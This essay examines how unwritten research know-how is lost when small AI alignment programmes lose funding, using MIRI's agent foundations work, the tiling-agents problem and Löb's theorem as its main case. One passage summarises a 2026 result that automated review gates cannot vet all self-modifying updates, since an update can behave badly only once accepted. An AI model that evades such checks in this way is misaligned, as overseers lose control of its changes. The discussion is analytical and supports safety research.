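# Loss of tacit knowledge when AI alignment research programmes go dormant

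## Tacit knowledge, agent foundations and what it means for a programme to go dormant

AI alignment research aims to make artificial intelligence systems do what their designers intend. Alignment researchers work in research programmes, whose members share questions, methods and standards of progress. Some programmes have only a handful of full-time researchers and one main source of money, and can stop within months. Their papers stay online, but it is unclear whether anyone could resume the work from those papers ten years later. Part of what a research group knows is tacit knowledge, which nobody has put, or perhaps could put, into words, equations or files.

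The question is now a practical one for agent foundations. This is mathematical and conceptual research into what agents are and how they reason, pursue goals and trust other agents, and it aims to make advanced AI safe. The Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a non-profit, organised this work into a programme and stopped supporting it in 2024.

### Kinds of tacit knowledge

The term "tacit knowledge" goes back to Michael Polanyi, a physical chemist turned philosopher, who started from the observation in *The Tacit Dimension* that "we can know more than we can tell". Shapin, in *An Example of the Good Life*, gives the usual example of cycling, where no rider can write instructions good enough for a beginner to read and then ride away. Explicit knowledge is written down so that a stranger can use it without meeting the people who wrote it. The sociologists Donald MacKenzie and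 Graham Spinardi, quoted in Carrigan's *Learning to build the bomb* (2007), distinguish the two kinds by whether the knowledge can be passed on effectively in documents and computer files.

Carrigan's own example comes from Iran's uranium enrichment programme. The engineers had plenty of information about how to build centrifuges, yet many of their machines went out of balance and disintegrated. Technicians had assembled the parts with bare hands, and a trace of sweat is enough to wreck a rotor turning 60,000 times a minute. The engineers lost a number of centrifuges and probably some weeks before they found the cause.

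*Tacit and Explicit Knowledge* (Collins, 2010) separates three kinds of knowledge that Polanyi's term had grouped together. Relational tacit knowledge is knowledge that someone could describe but has not, such as an unstated instruction to wear gloves. The holder may be keeping it secret, or may not realise that the learner needs to hear it, which Collins calls "mismatched saliences" in *Analysing Tacit Knowledge*. Somatic tacit knowledge is what a person's body can do without the person being able to say how, such as keeping a bicycle upright. Collective tacit knowledge belongs to a society or group, and includes the rules of a language and the sense of what other road users expect that lets a cyclist ride in traffic.

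Collins thinks that people could in principle spell out relational and somatic knowledge, but that there is no foreseeable way to spell out collective knowledge. In his example of the master baker, a machine can take over much of the work, but the people who bake and eat bread still have to judge how far a loaf can depart from the ideal and remain acceptable.

Theoretical work with paper and whiteboard involves little bodily skill, unless a trained eye for a suspicious proof counts as one. Relational and collective knowledge matter a great deal. A theorist who has spent a month on an idea that failed may never mention it, since failed ideas don't become papers. That unshared lesson is relational knowledge. The shared sense that one theorem is an advance while another is a trick looks much more like collective knowledge. Collins adds that the kinds usually occur together and feel alike to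 the person who lacks them, so a newcomer cannot tell in advance whether the missing piece could be explained in a sentence or would take several years of working alongside people who have it.

### The tiling-agents problem

Soares and Fallenstein (2014), in *Agent Foundations for Aligning Machine Intelligence with Human Interests*, explain the programme's aims with an analogy from chess. In 1836 Edgar Allan Poe argued that no mechanism could play the game. In 1950 Claude Shannon described an ideal player that searches the tree of possible moves and backtracks. Nobody can build the full tree, but anyone who understands the idea knows what a practical chess program is approximating. Soares and Fallenstein wanted an equivalent for intelligent agents in general and listed topics where work could begin: how an agent should model a world that contains it, how it should choose, how it should reason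 about logical facts it has not had time to compute, and how it should reason about agents more intelligent than itself.

The last topic includes the tiling-agents problem, which asks when an agent can trust a successor, or a modified version of itself, to keep the properties that made the original safe. The name comes from a pattern that repeats across a plane. Eliezer Yudkowsky and Marcello Herreshoff posed the problem in a 2013 paper, along with a condition they called the Vingean principle, after the novelist Vernor Vinge. Under this condition, a parent agent has to reason about its successor in general terms, because if it could work out in advance everything the successor would do, the successor would be no smarter than the parent.

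Suppose that the parent acts only when it has a proof that the action is safe, in a formal system T strong enough for ordinary arithmetic. It is considering switching on a successor that follows the same rule with the same T. By reading the successor's code, the parent can establish that T proves the safety of whatever the successor does. But before switching the successor on, it needs to conclude that those actions are in fact safe. To do that, it must accept that if T proves a statement about actions the parent has not examined, the statement is true.

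Löb's theorem, which the logician Martin Löb published in 1955, blocks that step. In plain words: if a system can prove "if I have a proof of this statement, then the statement is true", it can already prove the statement itself. Write □φ for "T has a proof of φ", and suppose that T proves □φ → φ. Self-reference allows a sentence L that T can prove equivalent to "if T proves L, then φ". Then:

1. T proves L → (□L → φ), which is half of the definition of L.
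2. T proves □L → (□□L → □φ), because T can prove that it has a proof of line 1, and provability passes through implications.
3. T proves □L → □□L, because T can check its own proofs.
4. T proves □L → □φ, from lines 2 and 3.
5. T proves □L → φ, from line 4 and the supposition.
6. Line 5 is what L asserts, so T proves L. It can therefore prove □L, and line 5 then yields φ.

If T could prove, for every statement φ, that a T-proof of φ implies φ, it could also prove "0 = 1". A consistent T can prove this implication only for statements it can already prove. So the parent would have to prove each of the successor's possible actions safe beforehand, which the Vingean principle rules out. An agent of this kind therefore cannot approve even an exact copy of itself. Weaver (2013) pointed out in *Paradoxes of rational agency and formal systems that verify their own soundness*, a response to the tiling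 paper, that the problem arises before any modification, since the agent cannot affirm the soundness of the reasoning it already uses.

The same problem arises outside formal proof. The derivation used three facts about provability (when T proves something, it can prove that it has done so; provability passes through implications; and T can prove that the first fact holds in general). Any notion of knowledge or belief with these properties has the same problem once self-referential sentences are allowed. *Löb-Safe Logics for Reflective Agents* (2024) examines the standard logics of knowledge and belief that economists, computer scientists and philosophers use to model agents, finds that they run into this obstacle, and proposes two replacements that avoid it.

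### What a theoretical paper leaves out

All of the above is explicit knowledge. A competent logician could learn it from the published papers in about a week, but would then have trouble building on it.

A parent can vouch for its successor if it reasons in a stronger system, but then each generation's system is weaker than the last, and the chain of trusted successors eventually ends. *Loebian cooperation in the tiling agents problem*, a forum post, considers a different repair in a toy version of the problem. A program X must say yes whenever someone offers it chocolate, and it must also decide whether to accept another program, Y, as its successor. A winner is a program that never refuses chocolate, either directly or through its successors. Suppose X accepts Y exactly when ordinary arithmetic proves "if X is a winner, then Y is a winner". X accepts itself under this rule, but it also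 accepts every loser. A winner by definition never accepts a loser as its successor, so arithmetic can prove that if X accepts Y, then X's being a winner implies Y's being one. But "X accepts Y" just means that arithmetic proves this implication. Arithmetic therefore proves that if the implication is provable, it is true, and by Löb's theorem it must then prove the implication itself, whatever Y is.

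The post's second rule works because it counts steps, which avoids the circularity. X accepts Y when arithmetic proves that Y cannot lose in fewer steps than X. X cannot lose in one step, so neither can an accepted Y, provided arithmetic is sound. It follows that X cannot lose in two steps, and so on for any number of steps.

A polished paper would give the second rule and its proof, but a newcomer is likely to invent the first. Someone who has made that mistake once learns to ask of any new rule, "Does Löb's theorem make this accept everything?" The same question rules out another natural idea, which is to call an action acceptable if it is safe or if T proves it acceptable. That definition makes every action acceptable, by the same theorem.

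The post shows that failed repairs are sometimes published, at least on a forum, but the record is patchy. In *Working through a small tiling result*, Payor (2025) tried a repair in which the program proves that safety proofs will exist in future, instead of proving safety directly. He noted that someone had voiced the idea thirteen years earlier, and asked readers for references and for reasons why it was not a great solution, which a maintained list of attempts would have provided.

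Papers also often leave out which assumptions are harmless. The clearest evidence comes from an exception, *Understanding Trust* (Demski, Hsia and Rapoport, 2025), which moves from proof-based agents to agents that maximise expected utility. It redefines trust so that one agent trusts another if, given the chance to modify the other, it would not prefer to. The paper studies updateless decision theory, which Wei Dai proposed in 2009 and under which an agent takes the action it would have wanted to commit to before learning what situation it was in. In one version, the agent picks a complete plan for all situations at once. *Understanding Trust* proves that such an agent never strictly prefers a plan involving self-modification, assuming the world is "fair", meaning that payoffs depend on how an agent behaves and not on how it computes its behaviour. The proof takes a few lines. For every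 self-modifying plan, there is another that produces the same outward behaviour without the modification, and fairness makes the two equally good.

The fairness assumption is harmless, or at least unavoidable, because without it the environment could punish agents for tiling. Demski and colleagues still call their theorem unsatisfying. An agent that settles its whole plan in one computation doesn't have to rely on the judgement of a later self, so the theorem misses what the Vingean principle was meant to capture. For an agent that chooses one action at a time, they needed a further assumption that if a plan is at least as good as the agent's own, each single action in it must also look at least as good as the agent's own choice. They don't regard this assumption as harmless, because it gets the agent to trust itself by assuming that it rates its own decisions correctly, and they go on to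 look for weaker conditions.

Both theorems are valid, and a stranger who read only the statements would conclude that updateless agents tile and that the problem was largely solved. Demski and colleagues wrote down their verdicts on these theorems, so judgements about what counts as progress can sometimes be put into words, but someone will have to judge the next theorem afresh. The same difficulty arises in Yudkowsky and Herreshoff's paper, which contains two constructions in which each agent in an infinite sequence can justify activating the next without a steady loss of deductive power. In one of them, an agent that starts from ordinary arithmetic ends up believing that standard set theory is inconsistent. The theorem is the same whether this is a flaw in a solution or a sign that the approach is wrong, so someone has to judge which it is.

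It is even harder to learn from documents which question to work on next. Demski and colleagues moved to probabilistic agents because Stuart Armstrong had observed that Löb's theorem does not hold for probabilistic reasoning. Soares and Fallenstein had reported in 2014 that many of the same obstacles carry over into early probabilistic logics. Both statements can be true, since they may concern different kinds of probabilistic reasoner, but a reader with only the two papers has to work out alone whether probabilistic agents avoid the obstacles. In *Abstract advice to researchers tackling the difficult core problems of AGI alignment*, tsvibt takes the most extreme position, claiming after about a decade on the problem that no list of the right questions exists and telling newcomers, "You cannot read the understanding that you need." tsvibt admits that the essay gives no evidence for this,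 and it would take an experiment to find out whether a well-paid effort could write down more of what researchers know.

### From active to dormant, and back

A programme goes dormant in stages, and funding usually ends first. In *Leaving MIRI, Seeking Funding*, Demski (2024) reports that he had been without a job for over a month, had lost much of half a year's research time to the institute's decision and later to applications, and was asking readers for monthly donations. He intended to keep working on tiling, and a programme at this stage has lost little besides time.

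Then people take jobs elsewhere. Each keeps what he or she knows, but they stop arguing every day over whether a result is any good. If Collins is right that collective knowledge belongs to groups, it begins to disappear at this point, even though every individual expert is still alive and can be reached.

Teaching stops when there are no jobs to train people for. A programme's tacit knowledge passes from teachers to students, who later teach others, in what is called a mentorship chain. tsvibt's notes for mentors recommend watching how a student works and nudging them, much as a climbing coach might suggest trying more varied attempts without naming the foothold. This suggests that documents can't fully replace a mentor if the chain breaks, since they can't watch a student work. A programme is dormant once it has no steady funding, no full-time researchers and no new students, even though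 its papers survive. These losses don't always come in the same order. A volunteer may keep teaching after the funding ends, and a well-funded group may neglect to teach at all.

Finally, the last practitioners retire, die or lose touch with work they once knew well. Until then, newcomers can revive the programme with help from surviving members or their students. Afterwards, they can only reinvent it by rebuilding it from its documents and working out the unwritten skills afresh.

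The practical difference is that during a revival there is someone to ask. When Demski announced his departure from MIRI, a reader asked whether "tiling" meant something like high-fidelity copying. Demski replied that it mostly did, but that an agent might preserve its safety-relevant properties and change everything else about itself. The hard part, he said, was trusting something at least as intelligent as oneself whose behaviour one cannot predict in detail. His reply took a few sentences and could have saved the reader months of work on the wrong problem. Relational knowledge is this easy to pass on as long as someone who has it can be reached. *Understanding Trust*, which Demski wrote with two co-authors the following year, resembles a revival, although the programme had not gone fully dormant at the time.

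Outsiders can make some progress by reading the papers. In *The Self-Improvement Problem*, Moser, Frolov and colleagues (2026) at the German Research Center for Artificial Intelligence applied the question of successors to present-day systems that propose changes to their own code, prompts or tools. They asked whether an automated gate, such as a test suite or a second model acting as reviewer, could accept every real improvement and nothing else. They proved that no gate that always reaches a decision can do this in general. Their proof constructs an update that checks the gate's decision on itself, then behaves badly if accepted and well if rejected. A gate that requires a proof of improvement never accepts a bad update, but it fails to accept infinitely many good ones. Moser and colleagues cite the tiling papers as related work and build their proofs from classical computability theory,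 so the published work was evidently enough to preserve the question. But this is closer to a neighbouring field borrowing a problem than to reinvention, which would also require newcomers to regain a sense of which promising repairs fail and which theorems are worth having.

Reinvention may have some benefit. tsvibt urges newcomers to study what earlier researchers learned but to defer to them as little as possible, arguing that people go for years without questioning the background assumptions they took from others. People who rebuild a programme from its papers would inherit fewer of those assumptions, but they would have nobody to tell them which of their new ones somebody had already tried.

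## The case record: agent foundations at MIRI and after, 2013 to 2026

Several of the people who developed agent foundations still work on it and can answer newcomers' questions, so nobody has yet had to reinvent it from its papers. But the programme lost its main employer, MIRI, in 2024, and the period since then is the closest thing alignment research has to a test case for the loss of tacit knowledge. MIRI explained most of its decisions in public but published much less about what its researchers had tried, and that gap will matter more as the years pass.

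### From main focus to sideline, 2013–2023

MIRI has changed its purpose several times. Eliezer Yudkowsky founded it in 2000 with Brian and Sabine Atkins to bring about smarter-than-human AI as quickly as possible, assuming that a more intelligent mind would also be more moral. He dropped that assumption once he looked into it, and around 2003 the institute turned to what people now call alignment. From about 2006 to 2012 it mostly built communities of people who cared about risks from AI. It made agent foundations its main focus only in 2013, while also trying to get the small alignment field outside MIRI off to a good start.

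That lasted about four years. From 2017 to 2020 MIRI mainly pursued a different set of research directions, which involved much more engineering. The two programmes are easy to confuse, but MIRI's best-known admission of failure is about the second, not agent foundations. In December 2020 Nate Soares, who led the institute at the time, wrote that the research push begun in 2017 had "largely failed", meaning that neither he nor Yudkowsky had enough hope in it to keep it as their main focus.

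MIRI spent 2021 and 2022 looking for better plans and supported both programmes on a smaller scale. By the time agent foundations lost its place at the institute, it had been a sideline there for about seven years, but it was still active, with salaried, full-time researchers.

Teaching was probably the weak point. One outside critic complained that MIRI wanted to hire people who were already very good at alignment research and turned the rest away, which left it unclear how anyone was supposed to get good at it. Another reader replied that a competent beginner could quite easily get a grant to study the subject. That may be true, but a grant to study doesn't provide a teacher.

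MIRI changed course again in 2023 and announced the change in January 2024. Its objectives were now policy, public communication and research, and it expected research to rank below the other two. Its leaders made the change because they had lost hope that anyone would find a technical solution in time, partly because OpenAI's language models GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 were more impressive than some of them had expected. Politicians and the public were also taking the risk of extinction more seriously than MIRI's leaders had thought likely, which made an international agreement to halt AI development seem a little less unlikely.

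In the autumn of 2023, most of MIRI's researchers answered a poll on how many years away artificial general intelligence was (roughly, AI that can match people across most intellectual work). The median answer was nine years. The mean was 14.6, raised by one answer of 52. By then agent foundations had been an organised programme for ten years, and the tiling-agents problem, one of its first, was still open. Someone who believed the median answer could doubt that the programme would finish in time without finding fault with its questions.

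One MIRI staff member added a dissent to the announcement of the change. It argued that research was the institute's greater advantage in the medium to long term, and that MIRI could use its experience in agent foundations to produce theory for regulators and safety standards.

MIRI's *April 2024 Newsletter* (2024), the first since July 2022, repeated that communication and policy now came first, but said that the institute was continuing to support various technical research programmes. Abram Demski recalls that the institute's deliberations took up part of his research time in the first half of 2024. This suggests that his team's future may already have been in question by then, though an outsider would not have guessed it from the newsletter.

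### The parting of June 2024

MIRI (2024) announced on 14 June that the Agent Foundations team, including Scott Garrabrant, would leave at the end of the month and continue as independent researchers. Soares and Yudkowsky had set up the team and sponsored it within the institute. Both had become increasingly pessimistic about whether this type of work would yield significant results in the time available, given how fast AI capabilities were advancing, and had moved on to other priorities. Demski wrote more bluntly in *Leaving MIRI, Seeking Funding* that the institute had eliminated the team.

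The programme lost its place at MIRI because the two people who had vouched for it no longer expected it to succeed in time, not because money was short. MIRI spent between $5.4 million and $7.7 million a year from 2019 to 2024. Large donations in 2020 and 2021 had allowed it to go six years without a fundraiser, and it expected to end 2025 with $10 million in reserve. It could have gone on paying a small team of theorists. A larger endowment would not have removed the risk that the programme's backers would lose confidence in it, which is different from the risk funders usually worry about.

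MIRI's leaders considered at least two other options. One was to keep the team and have it work on different questions. The other was to let it become an independent group under MIRI's fiscal sponsorship, in which an established charity receives and administers donations for a project that has no charitable status of its own. Money given for agent foundations could have been spent only on that work. MIRI already had a similar arrangement with AI Impacts, a research group that studies the future of AI. The leaders decided that parting ways with the team made the most sense.

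The rejection of the second option puzzled some readers. They asked what MIRI, which wanted the world to halt AI development, expected people to do with the time gained. Theoretical work on alignment seemed an obvious answer, and sponsorship seemed a cheap way to keep it going. A MIRI employee replied that the institute still sponsored some alignment research and expected to sponsor more, but that its leaders did not have enough hope in agent foundations in particular. The employee personally thought it was better for the programme to exist than not.

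There was also a case for separating the research from MIRI. One person who had tried to help the team drafted an open letter against the decision, arguing that researchers in this field needed to be ready in case AI tools suddenly made theoretical work much faster, but decided not to publish it after talking with the team. The reasoning was that the researchers would be better off in their own organisation, which could raise its own money and choose its own questions, than in one whose leaders had given up on their work. Another reader added that some funders disliked MIRI's politics and might find the research easier to support once it was separate from the campaigning. These arguments were reasonable, provided that somebody set up the new organisation.

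In December 2025, MIRI told donors that it was still supporting a small amount of in-house alignment work. A former manager of its communications team, who left early in 2026, also insisted that MIRI had never stopped doing technical research, but would not estimate how many people were involved. Some of MIRI's technical knowledge may therefore still be in use there, but it would be a mistake to count this work as a continuation of agent foundations without knowing what it is about.

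### What private research did to the record

Years before the parting, MIRI had made its research closed by default, so researchers needed a reason to publish a result. MIRI worried that a good enough theory of how minds work might also help somebody build superintelligent AI sooner.

A MIRI employee who defended the institute to potential donors around the end of 2025 thought that outsiders made too much of this policy. The employee said that MIRI publishes no full list of its projects and their costs mainly because it looks for donors who will back unusual bets without a detailed justification of each one. That may well be true, but it makes little difference to an outsider trying to reconstruct the work, who still has no full list.

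The critic who had complained about training also wrote that, for some research areas, nobody outside MIRI really knew what it had tried, what had failed, or how. Yudkowsky had linked to several papers on corrigibility and labelled them failures. (A corrigible AI system does not resist being corrected or switched off.) But the critic knew of no fuller post-mortems of MIRI's technical approaches, although its staff had written at length about their strategic mistakes. Outsiders could therefore either repeat the technical mistakes or take MIRI's conclusions on trust.

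This complaint goes too far as a description of agent foundations. The team published a good deal, including the tiling papers, and researchers discussed some of their failed repairs on public forums. The complaint fits MIRI's larger and less successful projects better. The employee who answered donors' questions called the Agent Foundations team a clear success in its day, but said that a later research push, an ambitious project involving many people, had produced essentially nothing. The employee thought the later project had been the right bet. Outsiders who want to know why it failed have little information beyond this assessment.

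Secrecy also blurs the line between tacit and explicit knowledge. Suppose a MIRI researcher spent three months on an idea, found out why it could not work and wrote a clear internal memo. The lesson is written down, but outsiders can no more use it than if it had never been recorded. In Collins's terms it is relational knowledge, the easiest kind to rescue. MIRI could publish the memo, or the researcher could tell somebody who is about to try the same idea. Once the researcher has forgotten the lesson and the memo is lost, someone will have to repeat the three months of work.

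In *Leaving MIRI, Seeking Funding*, Demski complains about the effect of secrecy on ongoing research. He describes feeling somewhat burned out on highly secretive work. There had always been an idea at MIRI that something would happen if the researchers came up with something good enough, but he was never sure what. He also thinks that private research is significantly slower because it lacks the feedback that public research gets, although some of his colleagues at MIRI disagreed. He still thinks some work should stay private or even highly secret, roughly the kind that would reveal dangerous AI capabilities.

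If he is right about feedback, secrecy damages the written record in two ways. MIRI withheld some results, and its researchers also had fewer occasions to explain their work in writing. People who talk mainly to colleagues don't have to spell out what everyone already knows. Outsiders make them do so, often by asking a naive question, as when a reader asked Demski whether tiling meant copying.

After leaving, Demski planned to write more for public forums, and perhaps for academic journals, and began to hold some of his research video calls as open discussions. The calls may turn out to be the more useful change, because listeners can hear two researchers take up a bad idea, examine it and drop it. That is much closer to what a student learns from a mentor than a paper is, since a paper presents only the idea the researchers kept.

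### Researchers without an institution

The new organisation never fully formed. In the weeks after the announcement, helpers looked for a fiscal sponsor and expected to create an umbrella body that would host the researchers individually, hoping they would later form a team. The researchers had not yet settled on a leader or a common agenda. Some sympathisers thought this was healthy, since researchers might discover more by following their own judgement than by having to agree on a plan. But it also meant that funders had no group to back.

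The helpers set up the Agent Foundations Field Network (AFFINE), which applied to the Survival and Flourishing Fund, a major funder in this area, on behalf of several former MIRI researchers. It received only relatively small amounts. One of the people involved later said that the lack of an institutional home was still the biggest problem, and that individuals were applying for money separately.

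By the definition of dormancy set out earlier, the programme had now lost one of the three things it needed, steady funding, but not the other two. People inside and outside MIRI advised Demski to carry on with roughly what he had been doing, and he did. His paper with Hsia and Rapoport came out the following year. Garrabrant seems to have stayed in the conversation too. At the end of its *Shallow review of technical AI safety, 2025*, the research consultancy Arb Research quotes a researcher with a decade in the field, who describes how partnerships begin with a sense of common purpose and then drift apart when two people disagree on a matter of taste. One spring this changed. The researcher gave a talk that had hardly changed in a year, had an excited discussion about it with Garrabrant, and over the following weeks found that the usual circle of colleagues seemed to have arrived at a shared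 space.

If a group's sense of which results matter is held collectively, it should fade when the group stops sharing an office. The quotation is one person's impression, but it suggests that the fading can begin well before then, while everyone is still employed and productive, and that conversation can reverse it. Former colleagues can keep talking without an employer, but they need a reason to keep meeting, which their employer used to provide.

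Conferences provide some of that. Iliad's *Announcing: Agent Foundations 2026 at CMU* invited applications for a five-day meeting at Carnegie Mellon University in Pittsburgh from 2 to 6 March 2026. The meeting was the third in a series and had about 35 places. The topics included decision theory, causality and logical induction, a method that Garrabrant and colleagues at MIRI developed for assigning probabilities to mathematical statements not yet proved or refuted. A local student asked whether to apply despite having nothing to contribute, and the organisers said yes, though they could not promise a place. So the field had a regular meeting, open at least in principle to beginners, and enough people to fill a seminar room. Five days gives people time to argue about whether a theorem is any good, but not to train anyone.

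Training takes more of a teacher's attention. John Wentworth's work on natural abstractions, a neighbouring programme that asks how a mind forms its concepts and when one mind can translate another's, gives some idea of how much. On 1 January 2026 the former MIRI communications manager began studying it full time, with Wentworth as a part-time teacher. A few hours of his explanations gave the student about a week's worth of material to work through. The student, who had a strong background in software, soon found that Wentworth had a lot of information, and whole ways of organising it, that he had never properly written down or explained. The student made writing them down one of the year's tasks.

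In this case, getting the knowledge written down depended on having a student. Wentworth had published plenty and presumably could have written the rest at any time, but it took someone who did not understand the work to find what he had left out. The student also hoped that writing out the background would expose a missing or slightly wrong piece, and that fixing it would lead to new ideas. A programme without students loses these chances to find gaps and develop new ideas, as well as its next generation of researchers.

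### A mentorship chain: from MIRI to AFFINE

Tsvi Benson-Tilsen, a former MIRI researcher who writes online as tsvibt, mentored Mateusz Bagiński in 2024 during a fellowship at PIBBSS, which brings people from other disciplines into AI safety. Bagiński had two degrees in cognitive science and had worked as a programmer before settling on agent foundations. By 2026 he was teaching others. AFFINE was by then the name of a month-long seminar he created, which ran in the Czech countryside from late April to late May that year.

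AFFINE's *One Month to Study, Explain, and Try to Solve Superintelligence Alignment* (2026) proposed bringing about 35 people to a chateau, whether or not they already knew anything about AI safety. Participants would rotate through small groups in the first week, then form stable groups of three to five, work intensively through the third week, and finish with presentations. The organisers did not expect new research. Participants might choose a topic from a list, study it through reading and conversation until they really understood it, and then teach it to the others. A private donor paid for the month, and the organisers hoped to raise enough to keep about ten participants on for another eleven months.

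Johannes Mayer, who had tried to teach alignment research himself, argued in a comment on AFFINE's proposal that the organisers had no model of the skills they wanted to pass on. A researcher has to notice being confused and keep working when there is no obvious next step. In Mayer's experience, students avoid this by studying linear algebra or reading everything an established researcher has written, because those tasks are hard but the steps are clear. Mayer knew of only one person, Wentworth, who had thought seriously about how to teach the skills and then tried it on any scale, and he suspected that even Wentworth had passed on only a fraction of them.

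Bagiński answered that people who want to do original work should first read to learn which lines of thought predictably fail, and why. He also promised to work hard at passing on the research skills, in words or otherwise, but did not expect most participants to acquire them.

Bagiński and Mayer were describing different things that a programme can lose. Bagiński's list of failed paths is relational knowledge, which a well-kept document could hold if someone wrote one. Mayer was talking about a skill that he could describe quite well in a comment but could not get his students to practise. The proposal had a much better plan for the failed paths than for the skill. Mayer still thought the seminar was worth running, and he later served as one of its mentors.

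Thirty people took part. According to AFFINE, which was by then applying for funding for its next steps, planned talks and workshops filled four days of each week, and participants organised their own sessions on two more. The organisers thought the usual arrangement of one mentor and a few students could not grow, because there were too few good mentors, and that it did too little to make students think for themselves. They built an app where participants could mark the topics they could explain, so that anyone who wanted to learn about a problem in decision theory, for example, could book a session with someone who had just understood it. The organisers judged that most of the learning took place between participants.

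The organisers credited nineteen mentors, including Demski and Vanessa Kosoy, who leads a separate mathematical programme on agents and learning. Some mentors came only briefly, but for a month the thirty newcomers had access to a fair share of the people in the world who could answer their questions.

Getting the participants to behave like researchers proved harder. They assumed that the organisers were secretly judging them on output, whatever anyone told them, and tried to work out what would impress. Halfway through, the organisers called everybody together and told them to stop, because too many were trying to produce something presentable instead of thinking about the problem. The organisers believed that it finally helped to say plainly that they wanted ambitious theoretical thinking and nothing that anyone could finish in a month. Their evidence was the number of whiteboards that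 participants filled, wiped and filled again.

Participants rated their willingness to recommend the seminar at 9.1 out of 10, its effect on their understanding of the alignment problem at 8.6, and its long-term effect on their productivity at 8. A month later, they were still in touch with an average of 7.3 other participants. The organisers said that the numbers were really good but did not matter.

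The numbers show that participants enjoyed the month and made friends, which has some value in a field that has lost its common workplace, but they are very weak evidence of whether anyone acquired a researcher's tacit knowledge. The participants had chosen to come and the organisers had chosen them, there was no comparison group, and one month is too short for a long-term effect on anything. People who lack tacit knowledge often cannot tell that it is missing, so a beginner who has learned only the vocabulary might give the same answer, 8.6, as one who has learned the judgement. A better test would be to give each participant a plausible new rule for trusting a successor and see who thinks to check whether Löb's theorem makes the rule accept everything.

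The seminar also may not have been teaching agent foundations. One supporter of the original proposal expected it to produce more thinking about the foundations of alignment, but not necessarily about agent foundations. Participants heard about problems with expected utility theory and about Goodhart's law, which says that a measure tends to stop being a good one when somebody optimises for it. Some of them wanted careers in policy or public communication. The organisers first saw this as a selection mistake, but later as a benefit, because those participants reported learning more than they had at events designed for them. An attitude to research, and a suspicion of questions that are merely tractable, probably passed from Benson-Tilsen through Bagiński to these thirty people more reliably than the skill of proving tiling theorems did.

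For the next seminar, the organisers wanted a curriculum that began with the hard problems, fewer scheduled events and a specific mentor for each participant. The wish for mentors is telling, because the organisers had set out to do without that traditional arrangement. AFFINE scheduled the second seminar for January, and in October 2026 thezvi's newsletter *AI #192* listed an AFFINE seminar among ways for readers to get involved. The organisers, who proposed to pay themselves the minimum wage for two months of preparation, also planned to study the workshops that MIRI used to run. They could still do this by phoning some of the people who taught there, but in twenty years they would have to rely on archives.

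### Counting who is left

Head counts for a field this small are rough. *AI Safety Field Growth Analysis 2025* (2025) estimates full-time-equivalent staff at 70 technical organisations. Its author looked at each organisation's staff page, LinkedIn profiles and published work, then made an intuitive guess. The analysis lists MIRI with ten technical staff and a closing date of 2024. The three remaining organisations in the agent foundations category are Dovetail with five people, CORAL with two and Orthogonal with one. On these figures, organised agent foundations fell from 18 people to eight when MIRI's team left, out of 604 in technical AI safety.

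The true fall was smaller. A researcher who leaves an institute to work alone, as Demski did, drops out of a count of organisations without necessarily doing less research. The author also wrongly treats MIRI's technical work as finished. One reader noticed that the author's estimates for past years kept rising as overlooked people came to light, and calculated that the current total might be 50 to 100 per cent higher than estimated. If agent foundations was undercounted by as much, the organised part of the field has 12 to 16 people.

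Even so, people in agent foundations make up only a little over one per cent of the technical workforce, and their share is likely to shrink. The author estimates that the workforce grows by about 21 per cent a year. If it kept growing at that rate while the number of people in agent foundations stayed the same, their share would halve in under four years, and a student choosing a subject would be less and less likely to meet one of them.

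Arb Research reviewed public work on technical AI safety from the end of November 2024 to the end of November 2025, and grouped it by agenda instead of by organisation. It listed agent foundations as an active agenda with eight named researchers and ten pieces of output, one of them a report on a fellowship run by Dovetail. It listed Kosoy's programme separately, with three full-time equivalents. Corrigibility, which MIRI researchers did much to popularise, had two entries, each with between one and ten full-time equivalents. Most of the people named in those entries had never belonged to MIRI's team, so at least this idea has spread well beyond MIRI.

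The review ends with a "Graveyard" of agendas that the reviewers knew to be inactive. It lists three: a proposal called Adversarially Robust Augmentation and Distillation, about half of the work of Meta's research laboratory FAIR, and an effort to build a science of AI evaluations. Agent foundations is not among them. Orthogonal, the one-person organisation in the other count, appears in a separate list of groups that were active but had published nothing that year. One of AFFINE's organisers works at Orthogonal, so some of its time may have gone to AFFINE.

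An agenda could stay out of the Graveyard fairly easily. The reviewers spent about two hours on each entry, were not specialists in most of them, and relied on public work, so a few forum posts could be enough for an agenda to count as active. But even a few posts would have been unlikely if nobody was pursuing the agenda, and the reviewers checked with the people involved in most of the cases that looked inactive. Agent foundations was not dormant at the end of 2025 or in 2026, when it had a conference in March and new students in April. It has little or no steady funding, but it has both full-time researchers and beginners.

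Work on tiling agents, which Arb Research treats as a separate agenda, is more precarious. The reviewers estimated that it had between one and ten full-time equivalents and found four pieces of work from the year, but they named only one researcher, Demski. The only other authors were Hsia and Rapoport, who worked on one piece, and Payor, who wrote another alone. If Demski moved to another field, anyone who wanted to resume the work could still call him, but there might be nobody left whose main job was to know which repairs had failed.

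## Tests of rebuilding research from its written record, by people and by AI

If the few people who work on tiling agents moved to other fields, a newcomer would still have their papers, some forum threads and perhaps recordings of a few research calls. Nobody has tried to rebuild an alignment programme from such material, but people have tried to rebuild other kinds of research from documents, and AI agents have recently begun to do the same. These agents are systems that work through long tasks by themselves, writing and running code.

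### Copying the TEA laser

Early in 1970 a Canadian defence laboratory announced a gas laser that ran at atmospheric pressure. Higher pressure meant more power, and nobody else had run a gas laser above about half an atmosphere. The Transversely Excited Atmospheric Pressure CO2 laser, or TEA laser, cost between £500 and £2,000 to build, and anyone who had already made one could make another of the simplest type in a few days.

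Collins (1974), in *The TEA Set*, studied laboratories trying to build their first TEA laser. He found seven in Britain in the summer of 1971, interviewed their members at length, and later interviewed people at the five North American laboratories that had helped pass the technique to Britain. The laser suited his purpose because he could easily tell who had learned to build one.

Nobody Collins spoke to had built a working TEA laser from written sources alone, even with preprints and internal reports, although several had tried. The laboratories that succeeded had visited or telephoned one that already had a working laser, or had taken part in a staff exchange. In four of the twelve transfers of knowledge Collins traced between laboratories, somebody moved for a long stay. A single visit was often not enough, and laboratories whose first attempt failed went back with more questions. Collins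 also heard of two attempts to learn from a person who had all the details of the laser but had never built one, and both failed.

Authors left some things out on purpose. A member of the Canadian laboratory told Collins that what people publish is "never enough to enable anyone else to do it". The British universities felt they were competing with one another, and some scientists answered visitors' questions truthfully but volunteered nothing, to protect their lead.

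Other omissions were unintentional, such as one Collins describes in Physics Today's *Q&A*. A circuit diagram shows that a capacitor connects to the laser's top electrode, but not how long the connecting lead should be. Someone working from the diagram would naturally stand the heavy capacitor on the bench, which would make the lead too long. Its inductance, which slows changes in the current, would then be too high for the laser to work. A visitor to another laboratory would have seen the capacitor held close to the electrode in a metal frame, and could have copied the frame without knowing the reason for it.

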